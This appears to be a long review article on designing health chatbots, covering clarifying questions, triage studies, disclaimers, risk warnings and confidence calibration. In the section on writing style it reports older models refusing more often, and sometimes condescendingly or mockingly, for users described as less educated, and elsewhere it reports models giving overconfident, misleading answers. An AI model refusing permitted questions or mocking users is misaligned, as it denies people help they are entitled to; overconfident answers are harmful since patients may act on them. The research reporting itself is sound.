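Bean's participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models do better on written cases but still miss things. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of the three models tested on patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes recommended too little care and missed some warning signs.

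A test can also make models look worse than they are. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in 2026 that ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in more than half of emergencies, but they had instructed it to pick an answer even when it would normally ask a question. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, gave five newer models everyday messages without such restrictions. The models were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 63.6% in the exam format. The freedom to ask questions probably explains little of that gain, since each trial was a single message. In a follow-up on one asthma case, being able to answer in their own words instead of choosing a letter made the difference for three of the models.

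In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested how models first reply to a patient's vague message. They wrote four cases with openings such as "leg sore maybe pulled it" and ran them in July 2026 on three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The other three replies were to a patient who wrote "chest hurt", and in those all three models asked questions and gave emergency warnings. The models seem least likely to ask questions before giving advice when a message sounds harmless.

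A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the 9 replies to none, but it didn't make the models ask the right questions. One of the four patients was vomiting and had diabetes. When a simulated patient revealed only what the model asked about, the diabetes came out early in one of three chats without the instruction and in none of three with it. Hua and colleagues ran each case once per model and condition, so these counts are only illustrations. The models' final advice was usually cautious with or without the instruction, because the patient eventually volunteered the dangerous facts. None of these tests of newer models involved human users, and Bean's results are a reason not to assume people would fare as well.

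### Which questions to ask first

Doctors rely heavily on asking patients questions. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, doctors reached the final diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history alone for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

An assistant should ask a question early if different answers would lead to different advice. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define this idea formally in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*. A problem is underspecified if the known facts leave more than one possible answer. A set of missing facts is sufficient if learning them always leaves exactly one answer. The size of the smallest sufficient set, *k*, measures how much is missing.

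Suppose ibuprofen is suitable for the man unless he takes blood pressure tablets, has had a stomach ulcer or has kidney disease. Then *k* is three, because the assistant needs three answers to clear him to take it. A single yes is enough to send him to a pharmacist, so the assistant should first ask about the most likely or most dangerous of the three.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and other models on problems with missing facts in logic, mathematics, biology and medicine. The models detected that something was missing but underestimated how much. On logic problems with two missing facts, their estimates were too low about four times as often as too high. They also tended to stop asking questions too early. A poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking for relevant facts. Where one finding determines what to ask next, as in medical decision trees, asking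 in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually got all the facts it needed.

Telling a model to ask more questions is therefore not a reliable fix. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) recalls that models in MediQ, a 2024 test, made worse diagnoses when told to ask follow-up questions. It seems safer to specify what to ask about. For a new symptom, a sensible order is:

| Ask about | Why it can change the answer | Plain wording |
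|---|---|---|
| Danger signs | One yes can settle what to do | "Are you struggling to breathe?" |
| Duration and direction | A problem that starts suddenly or keeps getting worse is more worrying | "When did it start? Is it getting worse?" |
| Age | The same pain can mean different things at 25 and 60 | "How old are you?" |
| Medicines and long-term illness | People leave these out because they see no connection | "Do you take any tablets or injections?" |
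| Pregnancy, where possible | It affects both the likely causes and which medicines are safe | "Could you be pregnant?" |

The order of the questions should depend on the symptom. For the man's knee, the question about medicines should come early because he is asking about a drug. Hua's instruction, as summarised in the paper, lists age, location, severity, timing and danger signs but not medicines or existing illness, which may be why it did not reveal the diabetes.

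The number of questions people will put up with is uncertain and probably depends on how ill they feel. Three in the first reply is a reasonable guess, with a second round if the answers call for it. The questions should come before any long advice, since a person who feels terrible may not read to the end. If the user's first message contains a danger sign, the assistant should say what to do about it before asking anything.

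Users can also narrow the conversation without meaning to. Several of Bean's participants asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to say. An assistant can answer that stress is possible and then ask what else is going on. Another participant withheld information to test the chatbot. Briefly explaining why a question matters might discourage that.

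### Saying which missing fact would change the answer

When users skip a question or don't know the answer, the assistant has to give advice without that information. It should name the missing fact and explain how it would change the advice. For the man with the knee problem, the assistant could say, "You haven't said whether you take blood pressure tablets. If you do, check with a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen."

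Some users may not realise that the usual advice to see a doctor about "underlying medical conditions" applies to them. A man whose tablets have kept his blood pressure normal for years may not think he has a condition, and neither may someone who calls their diabetes a "sugar problem", as Hua's patient does. Naming the illness or the medicine gives people something they can recognise.

One or two such statements are probably enough. If the assistant lists every fact it lacks, the list becomes another general disclaimer and the user has to guess which item matters. The assistant can leave out any that wouldn't change its advice.

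### When the way a person writes changes the answer

People who write with difficulty may get different advice for the same problem. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took about 200 patient questions and changed the writing but kept the medical facts, for example by adding typos, stray spaces or exclamation marks, or by making the language more dramatic. They then compared the advice that four models, including GPT-4, gave on the original and altered questions.

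Across all the changes, advice on whether to manage the problem at home shifted about seven percentage points more often than when the researchers repeated the original question. Recommendations to stay at home when the patient needed more care rose by about four points. Dramatic language had the largest effect on the advice, about 13 points. Typing errors also changed the advice, but did not reliably push it towards less care. Gourabathina and colleagues describe the models as brittle and don't claim that any particular change will always push the advice in the same direction.

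Older models also gave worse answers to users who seemed to have little schooling. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before general-knowledge and science questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate on a test of common misconceptions when the biography described someone with less education or a non-native English speaker. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 44% of the time. The study did not test health conversations, though, and few people give a chatbot their biography.

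The gap looks much smaller in a newer test. In *MIRA* (2026), Xu, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models 60 low-risk health questions in many different wordings. Questions with less medical vocabulary and a looser structure got less complete answers with fewer concrete next steps, but casual wording alone did not make the answers less complete. The difference was consistent across the five models but small, about 0.12 points on the main measure's five-point scale. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. Higher-risk questions might show a larger gap, and nobody in the study had to act on the answers.

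Xu and colleagues also instructed the models to keep the medical content the same and adapt only the wording. Answers from four of the models became modestly more complete, while DeepSeek's left out slightly more of the information readers need. Even so, it seems right to keep the content the same, since people who need simpler words still need all the facts.

### Learning about reading and access without guessing

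Spelling is a poor guide to reading ability. A doctor typing with one thumb makes mistakes, and autocorrect hides the mistakes of someone who reads with difficulty. Dialect is also a poor guide. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used dialect as one of its cues for race and found that different cues led to different conclusions about how models treat people.

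An assistant can avoid most guessing about what users can do by using plain words with everyone and asking what would help. Anyone can answer "Would you like this as short steps, or with more detail?" without admitting to a difficulty. If the product can read aloud, the assistant can offer that too. For doses, it can ask what strength is printed on the packet and give the answer in tablets. We don't yet know how well such questions work in a chatbot, but they take little effort and leave the choice with the user.

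A conversational AI should ask users directly what care they can get, because a wrong guess can change where they go for help. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described the same persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in all six, but it recommended an emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic and in none in Japanese or Hindi. Adding a sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the rate by up to 76.7 percentage points in the languages other than English. When the English message placed the patient in Tokyo, the rate fell from 30% to 6.7%. The model was apparently using the language to guess the country. Some variation by country may be reasonable because health systems differ, but someone who writes in Japanese may well live in the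 United States.

The assistant can ask everyone which country they are in and whether they could see a doctor or pharmacist today. If they couldn't, it can ask whether the obstacle is cost, transport or something else. It should deal with any danger signs before asking these questions, because lack of money can change where someone should go for help but doesn't make chest pain less urgent.

### A worked example

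One of Hua's cases begins with the message "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". On 9 July 2026, Hua and colleagues sent it to ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5 Instant. The reply suggested small sips of water, bland food such as toast, and rest, then listed warning signs and four questions. The third question was about age and major medical conditions.

Most of that is good advice for food poisoning. But this patient uses insulin for diabetes and has skipped a dose because they aren't eating. Their belly hurts, their breathing is "kinda weird", and they plan to go to sleep. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. It can be fatal without hospital treatment.

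Three questions matter most here, and they could make up nearly the whole first reply:

1. "Do you have bad belly pain, strange breathing, confusion or blood in your vomit? If so, get emergency help now."
2. "Do you have diabetes or any other long-term illness, or take any tablets or injections?"
3. "When did the vomiting start, and can you keep water down?"

The first checks for danger and gives instructions, so the patient knows what to do even if they never write back. The second asks for a fact they may not connect with vomiting, and includes the word "injections" for patients who think of insulin as a shot. The third helps show how dehydrated they might be.

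Once the patient has answered, the advice changes: "Go to a hospital emergency department now. Don't go to sleep first. Vomiting, missed insulin, belly pain and strange breathing can mean a dangerous problem called ketoacidosis. I can't tell whether you have it, because that takes a blood test. If nobody can take you straight away, call an ambulance. Tell the staff that you have diabetes, that you have been vomiting since last night and that you skipped your insulin."

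If the patient had answered no to the first two questions, had been vomiting for only a few hours and was keeping water down, the advice about sips and toast would have been reasonable. The assistant still wouldn't know their age or whether they were pregnant, so it should add: "This advice is for an adult who isn't pregnant. If you are pregnant or asking about a child, tell me, because the advice may change."

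## Telling the user what the assistant is and is not

The man with the sore knee can tell the assistant about his blood pressure tablets, but he can't fill every gap by typing more. Nobody has examined his knee or looked at his prescription, and nobody will ring next week to ask how he is. An assistant can try to convey these limits with a fixed disclaimer, a structured account of the risks, or an explanation that changes how he sees the whole encounter (reframing).

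| Approach | What he might read | What he still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes" | Whether this answer is one of the mistakes, and how to check |
| Structured account of risks | An example of a chatbot recommending a painkiller without asking about other medicines, with a note on what went wrong | Whether the same thing has happened in his own chat |
| Reframing | "No doctor or pharmacist has read your question. All I know about you is what you type here." | Which facts about himself matter |

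Nobody seems to have compared all three in one experiment, so the evidence for each comes from separate studies that measured different things.

### The fall in disclaimers

Disclaimers within answers have become rare. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions that people often type into search engines, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medicines, mental health, and test results. They also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, paired with simple questions such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They ran each item three times between February and April 2025.

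The researchers counted a disclaimer only if the model stated its own limits, for example by writing that it was an AI or was not qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

| Model year | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Rates for individual models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, Grok Beta 6% |
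| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5%, others not listed |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 0%, Grok 3 0% |

The yearly averages suggest a smoother decline than the individual models do. The 2022 figure comes from a single model. Nine of the models that answered questions date from 2024, and if each counts equally, Gemini 1.5 Flash alone accounts for more than six percentage points of that year's 7.5% average. Most of the other 2024 models almost never used disclaimers. The decline is clearest at OpenAI, where disclaimers appeared in about a quarter of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and in none of GPT-4.5's.

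Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% among 2023 models to 1.05% among 2025 models. The 1.05% figure doesn't match their own results for individual models, which average about 10%. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers with images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only with skin images, 3.1% of the time. But Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them with 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of mammograms and skin images.

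Even when disclaimers were more common, they were often missing where a mistake could do the most harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of its answers about medicines and how they interact. The man asking about ibuprofen would almost never have seen one, even from the 2022 model. The models did better with images, adding disclaimers more often when the image showed something dangerous. GPT-4 Turbo gave one with 34% of all mammograms and with 52% of those in the most suspicious category.

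### Whether users lost any protection

Sharma and colleagues consider the decline dangerous because people may mistake a fluent, authoritative answer for one that a clinician has approved. Models that read the images more accurately also tended to give fewer disclaimers, and the researchers point out that even an accurate model can't replace professional advice. They want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is and how likely the user is to misunderstand.

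Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who worked on the study by Shekar and colleagues, suspects a commercial motive for dropping disclaimers. He told O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, that it might be one way for companies to win trust as they compete for users. He also thinks that leaving people to judge the answers frees the companies from having to give correct advice. He is an outsider interpreting the companies' motives, though it's reasonable to expect that people use a product more when it worries them less.

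Fixed disclaimers may sometimes work, though the evidence is mixed. Luettgau's participants had been told to treat the chatbot's advice with caution, but three-quarters of those who discussed a personal problem still said they had followed it. This gives some support to the opposing view, that nobody read the boilerplate and so users lost nothing when it was removed. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, by Jiawei Zhou and colleagues, describes the effects of generic disclaimers as questionable but also cites research in which disclaimers that stayed on the screen could reduce overreliance, depending on the task and the user.

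Users also lost less than the drop to 0.97% suggests. Sharma's team tested the models through programming interfaces, which don't show the general warning that ChatGPT and Gemini display at the bottom of the chat window. Their definition also excluded advice such as "see a pharmacist before you take this", which would help the man more than "I am an AI". Their count therefore doesn't show how often models give such referrals.

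Bringing back the disclaimers of 2022 would therefore do little for him. The adapted disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues recommend are more promising, because a disclaimer adapted to his case would have to mention his tablets.

Fixed disclaimers may also survive because they protect companies. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, OpenAI's rules prohibit using its tools to give tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The firm expects the tools to keep answering medical questions as before, and reads the change as an attempt to limit liability. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, a lawyer says that to sue for malpractice, a user needs some kind of agreement that the company would give legal advice, and that OpenAI's terms deny there is one. If the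 same reasoning holds for medicine, a company could benefit from a disclaimer even if no user reads it.

### What developers and the law ask for

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to give medical information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. The assistant should also briefly state that it is not a professional, recommend qualified help where appropriate, or do both, so OpenAI does not require a disclaimer in every medical answer.

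In one of the Spec's examples, a user gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly. The approved answer explains that a sudden drop in blood pressure typically causes this, lists possible reasons for the drop, and suggests seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. It doesn't say that the assistant isn't a doctor, so Sharma and colleagues would have recorded no disclaimer. A model that scored 0% in their study could still have been doing what OpenAI wanted.

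Another weakness of the example is that the assistant gives "certain medications" as a possible cause without asking what the user takes. Blood pressure tablets often cause this kind of dizziness, and a man who has taken them for years might not think of them.

The Spec also rejects disclaimers that take the place of help. If a user is thinking of suicide, the assistant should not begin by explaining that it isn't a therapist and telling them to find one. If a user asks about buying shares, it should not just explain that it isn't a financial adviser and list what an investor should consider.

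The Spec's section on honesty is more demanding. It asks the assistant to be open about its knowledge and abilities, especially "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". By that standard, the assistant should tell the man that its answer on ibuprofen doesn't account for his other medicines, since this could change what he does.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* have since listed a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced unnecessary "caveats" and an August 2026 revision of the Spec that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The two changes are compatible if the removed caveats were boilerplate, but not if they included warnings like the one about the man's tablets. The Spec also doesn't show how the models behave in practice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target, without claiming that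 the models already meet it.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats needless caveats as a fault. It forbids Claude from denying that it is an AI when someone sincerely asks.

The law mostly addresses impersonation. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from using titles or wording that suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. These rules matter for a user who thinks a nurse is typing, but the man with the knee already knows he is using a chatbot. Neither rule requires anyone to tell him what information about him the chatbot lacks.

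### Showing people what can go wrong

Zhou and colleagues tested whether more detailed warnings work better than "AI can make mistakes". They recruited 500 American adults through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and randomly assigned them to five groups.

One group of 116 people saw only the words "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of some sample chats. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each of which named and explained a risk, showed a health conversation in which it occurred, and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. In one conversation, a user mentions a "partner" and the chatbot assumes a husband.

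The four groups who read cards received different versions. Some cards described the general risks of language models, and others described risks specific to health. Half of the versions also included cards on how language models work, explaining, for example, that they generate text by probability and often can't trace their sources. Everyone then read the same five chats about prediabetes, low mood, loneliness, knee arthritis and healthy eating, with answers written by GPT-5.2.

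| Comparison | Effect on trust | Effect on confidence about when to rely on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any risk cards, against the disclaimer alone | Fell from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (0.45 of a standard deviation) | No clear change (3.97 and 3.85) |
| Health-specific cards, against general cards | Lower by a further 0.26 of a standard deviation | No clear change |
| Cards explaining how models work, against none | Lower by 0.21, which could be due to chance | No clear change |

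The cards clearly lowered trust, and the health-specific cards lowered it more, even though the general ones also used health conversations as examples. Organising a warning around the decision the person faces seems to help. Explaining how language models work added little detectable effect in the study.

Besides lowering trust, Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to make people more confident about when to use a chatbot, but that didn't happen. The written comments may explain why. Many participants concluded that they should check important information, but few wrote what they would check or how. The researchers compare this with a warning about smoking, which implies a clear action, quitting. After reading that chatbots make mistakes, the man would still not know whether to take the ibuprofen.

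The experiment also didn't test whether people got better at telling good answers from bad ones, which is what a useful warning should achieve.

Trust fell on every part of the scale, including willingness to share personal information, which covered contact details and the specifics of a health problem. A warning that makes the man less willing to mention his blood pressure tablets could make the assistant's answer worse, though people have good reason to be careful with private information. The study didn't test this, because its chats were scripted. The assistant should probably follow a warning straight away with a question about medicines and a brief reason for asking.

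Some participants also drew the wrong conclusions. After reading an example about privacy, one believed that a chatbot could retrieve a real person's medical records. Another suggested that the bad examples didn't match their own experience because they paid $20 a month for ChatGPT. Others felt they already understood the risks and worried mainly about other people.

### Who the warnings helped

Zhou and colleagues measured AI literacy with two questions, one about what a language model does and one about how to treat the information it gives. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those with the lowest scores trusted chatbots most and were most confident that they knew when to rely on them. The risk cards lowered trust most among people with low scores, bringing their trust closer to everyone else's.

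Only people who scored well on AI literacy became more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, while people who dislike analytical thinking became less confident. Zhou and colleagues see this as a possible backfire, and it may be one if the person ends up confused or gives up on a useful source of help. But some doubt is an improvement for someone who was confident without good reason. The study can't distinguish these cases because it measured only how confident people felt, not whether they judged correctly.

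These differences between groups are also less certain than the main result. The researchers ran at least ten such exploratory tests, and only the link between AI literacy and confidence would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

The effect of the warnings depended on the task. Participants rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and a search engine for five kinds of task. The warnings shifted them towards search by about 0.3 of a standard deviation both for medical questions and for managing a condition such as arthritis. They made no measurable difference for emotional companionship, the one task for which all five groups preferred the chatbot.

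That preference is unsurprising, since the alternative was a list of web pages, and the result might have been different with a friend or a helpline. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value a chatbot's company for its immediacy and lack of judgement, which are easier to notice than the risks described on the cards. A warning about factual errors seems unlikely to sway someone who wants company. Telling a lonely user that nobody will notice if they stop writing to the chatbot might help more.

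The people most likely to need a warning were largely missing from the study. Participants were regular internet users, 55% had at least a bachelor's degree, and at most eight of the 500 lacked a high-school diploma. The researchers took the wording of the cards mostly unchanged from academic lists of risks, so some of it may be too technical for readers without an academic background. They showed the cards only once and measured the effects in the same session, so the study doesn't show whether the drop in trust lasts once a person has had a few good answers.

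### Changing how people see the encounter

In *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) tested a way to help patients understand that a clinical trial differs from care arranged for their own benefit, without relying on a list of risks. They thought that ordinary consent often fails because patients fit each new fact into a story about their own illness and treatment. The 25-year-old woman seems to have done this when she defined "random" correctly but hoped that her own medication wouldn't be chosen by chance.

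The researchers therefore tried to change the story before giving patients the facts. They recruited 154 people who were receiving treatment for heart disease, cancer, diabetes, high blood pressure or depression, and asked them to consider joining an imaginary trial for their own condition. Eighty saw a standard consent presentation. The other 74 first watched a 12-minute slideshow with narration and animation, which made five points:

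1. The researchers are running the trial because they don't know whether the new treatment is better than the standard one. If they knew, there would be no need for a trial.
2. Chance decides who gets which treatment, and the researchers can't influence it. This keeps the comparison fair.
3. The trial limits doses and other medicines, because the results might not be valid otherwise.
4. Neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which drug, so their expectations can't distort the results.
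5. All these rules exist to make the results valid, and none of them is there to improve the participants' care.

Everyone then completed a ten-item questionnaire scored from 10 to 50, with higher scores meaning more misconception. The standard group averaged 30.9 and the slideshow group 24.9, a six-point difference roughly equivalent to correcting two or three wrong answers. The paper's abstract gives 26.4 for the slideshow group, but the six-point difference fits the 24.9 in the results table. Using 26.4 would reduce the difference to 4.5 points, just below the five that the researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

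The slideshow group was also better educated (43% had a college degree, compared with 31% of the standard group), and people with more education had fewer misconceptions. But the difference between the groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for education, and misconception was lower with the slideshow at every level of education. This is more encouraging for people with little schooling than Zhou's results are, since 28% of these patients had no more than a high-school education.

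About 52% of people who watched the slideshow said they would join the trial, compared with 56% of those who didn't watch it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a real drop, and nobody had to actually join. Still, people who were willing to join had almost exactly the same average misconception score as people who weren't, so the misconception may not have been what attracted them. If the same holds for chatbots, an assistant could correct users' misconceptions about itself without driving away those who have nobody else to ask.

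Christopher and colleagues' slideshow reduced misconception, at least on a questionnaire completed straight afterwards, while Zhou's cards on how language models work had no clear effect on trust. One possible reason is that the slideshow linked each explanation to the patient's own treatment. A patient who hears that their drug will be chosen at random learns something about what will happen to them, whereas a chatbot user who hears that the model generates text by probability still has to work out what that means for their knee. This is a guess, since the two studies measured different outcomes and the slideshow may simply have allowed more time for explanation.

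### A draft message for a chatbot

A chatbot can't ask people to watch 12 minutes of slides before it answers a question about ibuprofen. It could show a much shorter message before its first health answer:

> I am a computer program, and no doctor, nurse or pharmacist has read your question. I can't examine you, and all I know about you is what you type here. If you leave something out, I may not notice, and my answer may be wrong for you. A wrong answer can sound just as sure as a right one. Nobody will check on you later. It helps if you tell me about any illness you have and any medicines you take. It's best to ask a pharmacist before you start a new medicine.

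The message borrows four of the slideshow's five points, with some changes.

| Point in the slideshow | Counterpart in the message |
|---|---|
| The researchers don't know which treatment is better | The assistant may not notice that a fact is missing |
| Chance picks the treatment | No professional has read the question |
| The rules limit how far doctors can adjust treatment | The assistant can't examine the user and knows only what they type |
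| Neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which drug | Right and wrong answers can sound alike |

The slideshow's last point, that the rules don't exist for the participants' benefit, has no good counterpart in the message, because companies do offer assistants as help. Mentioning the company's commercial interests wouldn't help the man decide about ibuprofen. The message instead tells him that nobody will follow up, which someone used to a family doctor might not expect.

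The last two sentences tell him what to do. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of 127 papers, which found that frightening health messages worked better when they also explained how to respond to the danger. If the warning makes him reluctant to share details, asking about illnesses and medicines may also offset that.

The message has to be true of the product. If an assistant can read the user's medical records, "all I know about you is what you type here" is false, and the assistant should say what it can and can't see. If there is a danger sign, the assistant should give advice on it before giving this message or asking questions.

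After this message, the answer about the knee still needs its own warning about blood pressure tablets. On later visits, a short reminder would probably be enough: "I only know what you tell me. Has anything changed with your medicines?"

Nobody has tested this message. Researchers have tried other chatbot framings with health workers in India, but the draft is based mainly on one trial about a different kind of misunderstanding. That trial tested the slideshow as a whole, so it can't show which of the five points mattered or whether the four borrowed here would work without the fifth. It also doesn't show that half a minute of reading can replace 12 minutes of narration, that people will keep reading a message they have seen before, or that those who understand it will act any differently.

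The narration could matter most for people who have trouble reading. Christopher and colleagues added it partly for them, and nine participants also asked to have the questionnaire read aloud. An assistant that can speak should offer to read the message aloud, which would make the message a little closer to what those patients received.

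## Expressing uncertainty so that it is understood

Suppose the assistant tells the man with the sore knee that ibuprofen is "probably fine" with his blood pressure tablets. The assistant may say "probably" about answers that are wrong half the time. Or it may say "probably" about answers that are right seven times in ten, but he takes it to mean something close to "yes". Improving the model wouldn't correct his misreading, and clearer wording wouldn't help if the model can't detect when it is likely to be wrong, so researchers measure the two problems separately.

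### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is well calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort *N* answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

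ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence, and acc(Bₘ) is the share that are correct. The table shows this calculation for 100 invented answers.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 13 (65%) | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 5 points | 1.5 |
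| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 points | 7.5 |
| All | 100 | 74 | | 11.0 |

The ECE is 11 percentage points, or 0.11. It does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, and this model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. Most of the error comes from the answers given with 95% confidence, which a user is probably least inclined to check.

If the model gave all 100 answers with 74% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use that confidence to tell the correct answers from the wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

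### Confidence when the right answer is missing

A model that is well calibrated on one kind of question may not be on another. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for a confidence score with each answer. GPT-5 got 82.8% right with an average confidence of 80.9%, and its expected calibration error was only 0.04. GPT-4o got fewer right (78.4%) but was more confident (90.9%).

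The researchers then removed the correct option from each question and added "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19.2% of the time, about half as often as GPT-4o. Its average confidence fell to 69%, which is still high given that every other option was wrong. However, it gave wrong answers with at least 80% confidence less often than GPT-4o (on 18.6% of questions, compared with 42.8%).

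This is an imperfect stand-in for a patient who leaves something out. The questions still contained all the clinical facts, and only the list of options was faulty, so "none of these" would have been a more accurate choice than "insufficient information". In another part of the study, a warning that details might be missing barely changed the models' confidence, but no details were missing there, so there was little reason for it to fall. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5. Still, the man who doesn't mention his tablets is relying on the model to recognise that all the answers it is considering may be wrong for him, and GPT-5 did this poorly.

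### Whether hedging words track confidence

Users usually see hedges such as "probably" and "I think" rather than a confidence score. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested whether 16 models hedged in line with their confidence. They measured a model's internal confidence by having it answer the same question 20 more times and calculating the share of those answers that agreed with the original. A separate model rated how decisive the original wording sounded. These ratings matched the models' internal confidence poorly, and simply asking the models to express uncertainty helped only a little. Instructions to reflect on their own confidence improved the match by up to 61%.

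A model might still use "perhaps" consistently, even if the word reflects a different level of confidence than it does when people use it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They calculated a model's average confidence when it used each hedge on one set of questions, then used that average to predict its confidence when the same hedge appeared again. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by about 11 points on similar questions and 26 points on different sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 8 and 12 points, but its average confidence hardly differed from one hedge to another. A user who learned how confident GPT-5 was when it said "likely" about colds couldn't safely assume the same confidence when it said "likely" about drug interactions.

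Both studies define confidence as agreement among repeated answers. A model can repeat the same mistake 20 times, so a hedge that perfectly matched this kind of confidence could still mislead.

The problem seems to be worse in languages other than English. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared seven languages using small and medium-sized open models. Calibration was significantly better in English than in German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin or Hindi, though not French. Seven to ten people per language also gave the lowest and highest confidence that each phrase suggested to them. Italian and Hindi speakers saw more confidence in the weakest phrases than English speakers did, while Japanese speakers saw less in the strongest. A model wrote the phrases, and native speakers didn't check all of them beforehand, so awkward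 wording may explain some of these differences. Even so, developers shouldn't assume that a hedge tested in English will convey the same doubt in translation.

### What people think the model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both problems on the same answers. In the main experiments, 301 American adults read answers with explanations from one of three models and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers took each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, and participants never saw those probabilities.

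| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE: the model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE: people reading ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE: people reading matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: the model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: people reading ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: people reading matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

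When people read ordinary explanations, they were much worse calibrated than the models on exam questions, mainly because they trusted the answers too much. On trivia they were nearly as well calibrated as the model, but still little better than chance at picking out the wrong answers. The models' probabilities were useful for judging which answers to doubt, but the explanations didn't convey that information.

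Participants were more confident in explanations with a median length of 64 to 115 words than in those of 24 to 34 words, and least confident when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that explains an uncertain answer at length may therefore reduce doubt that the user should have.

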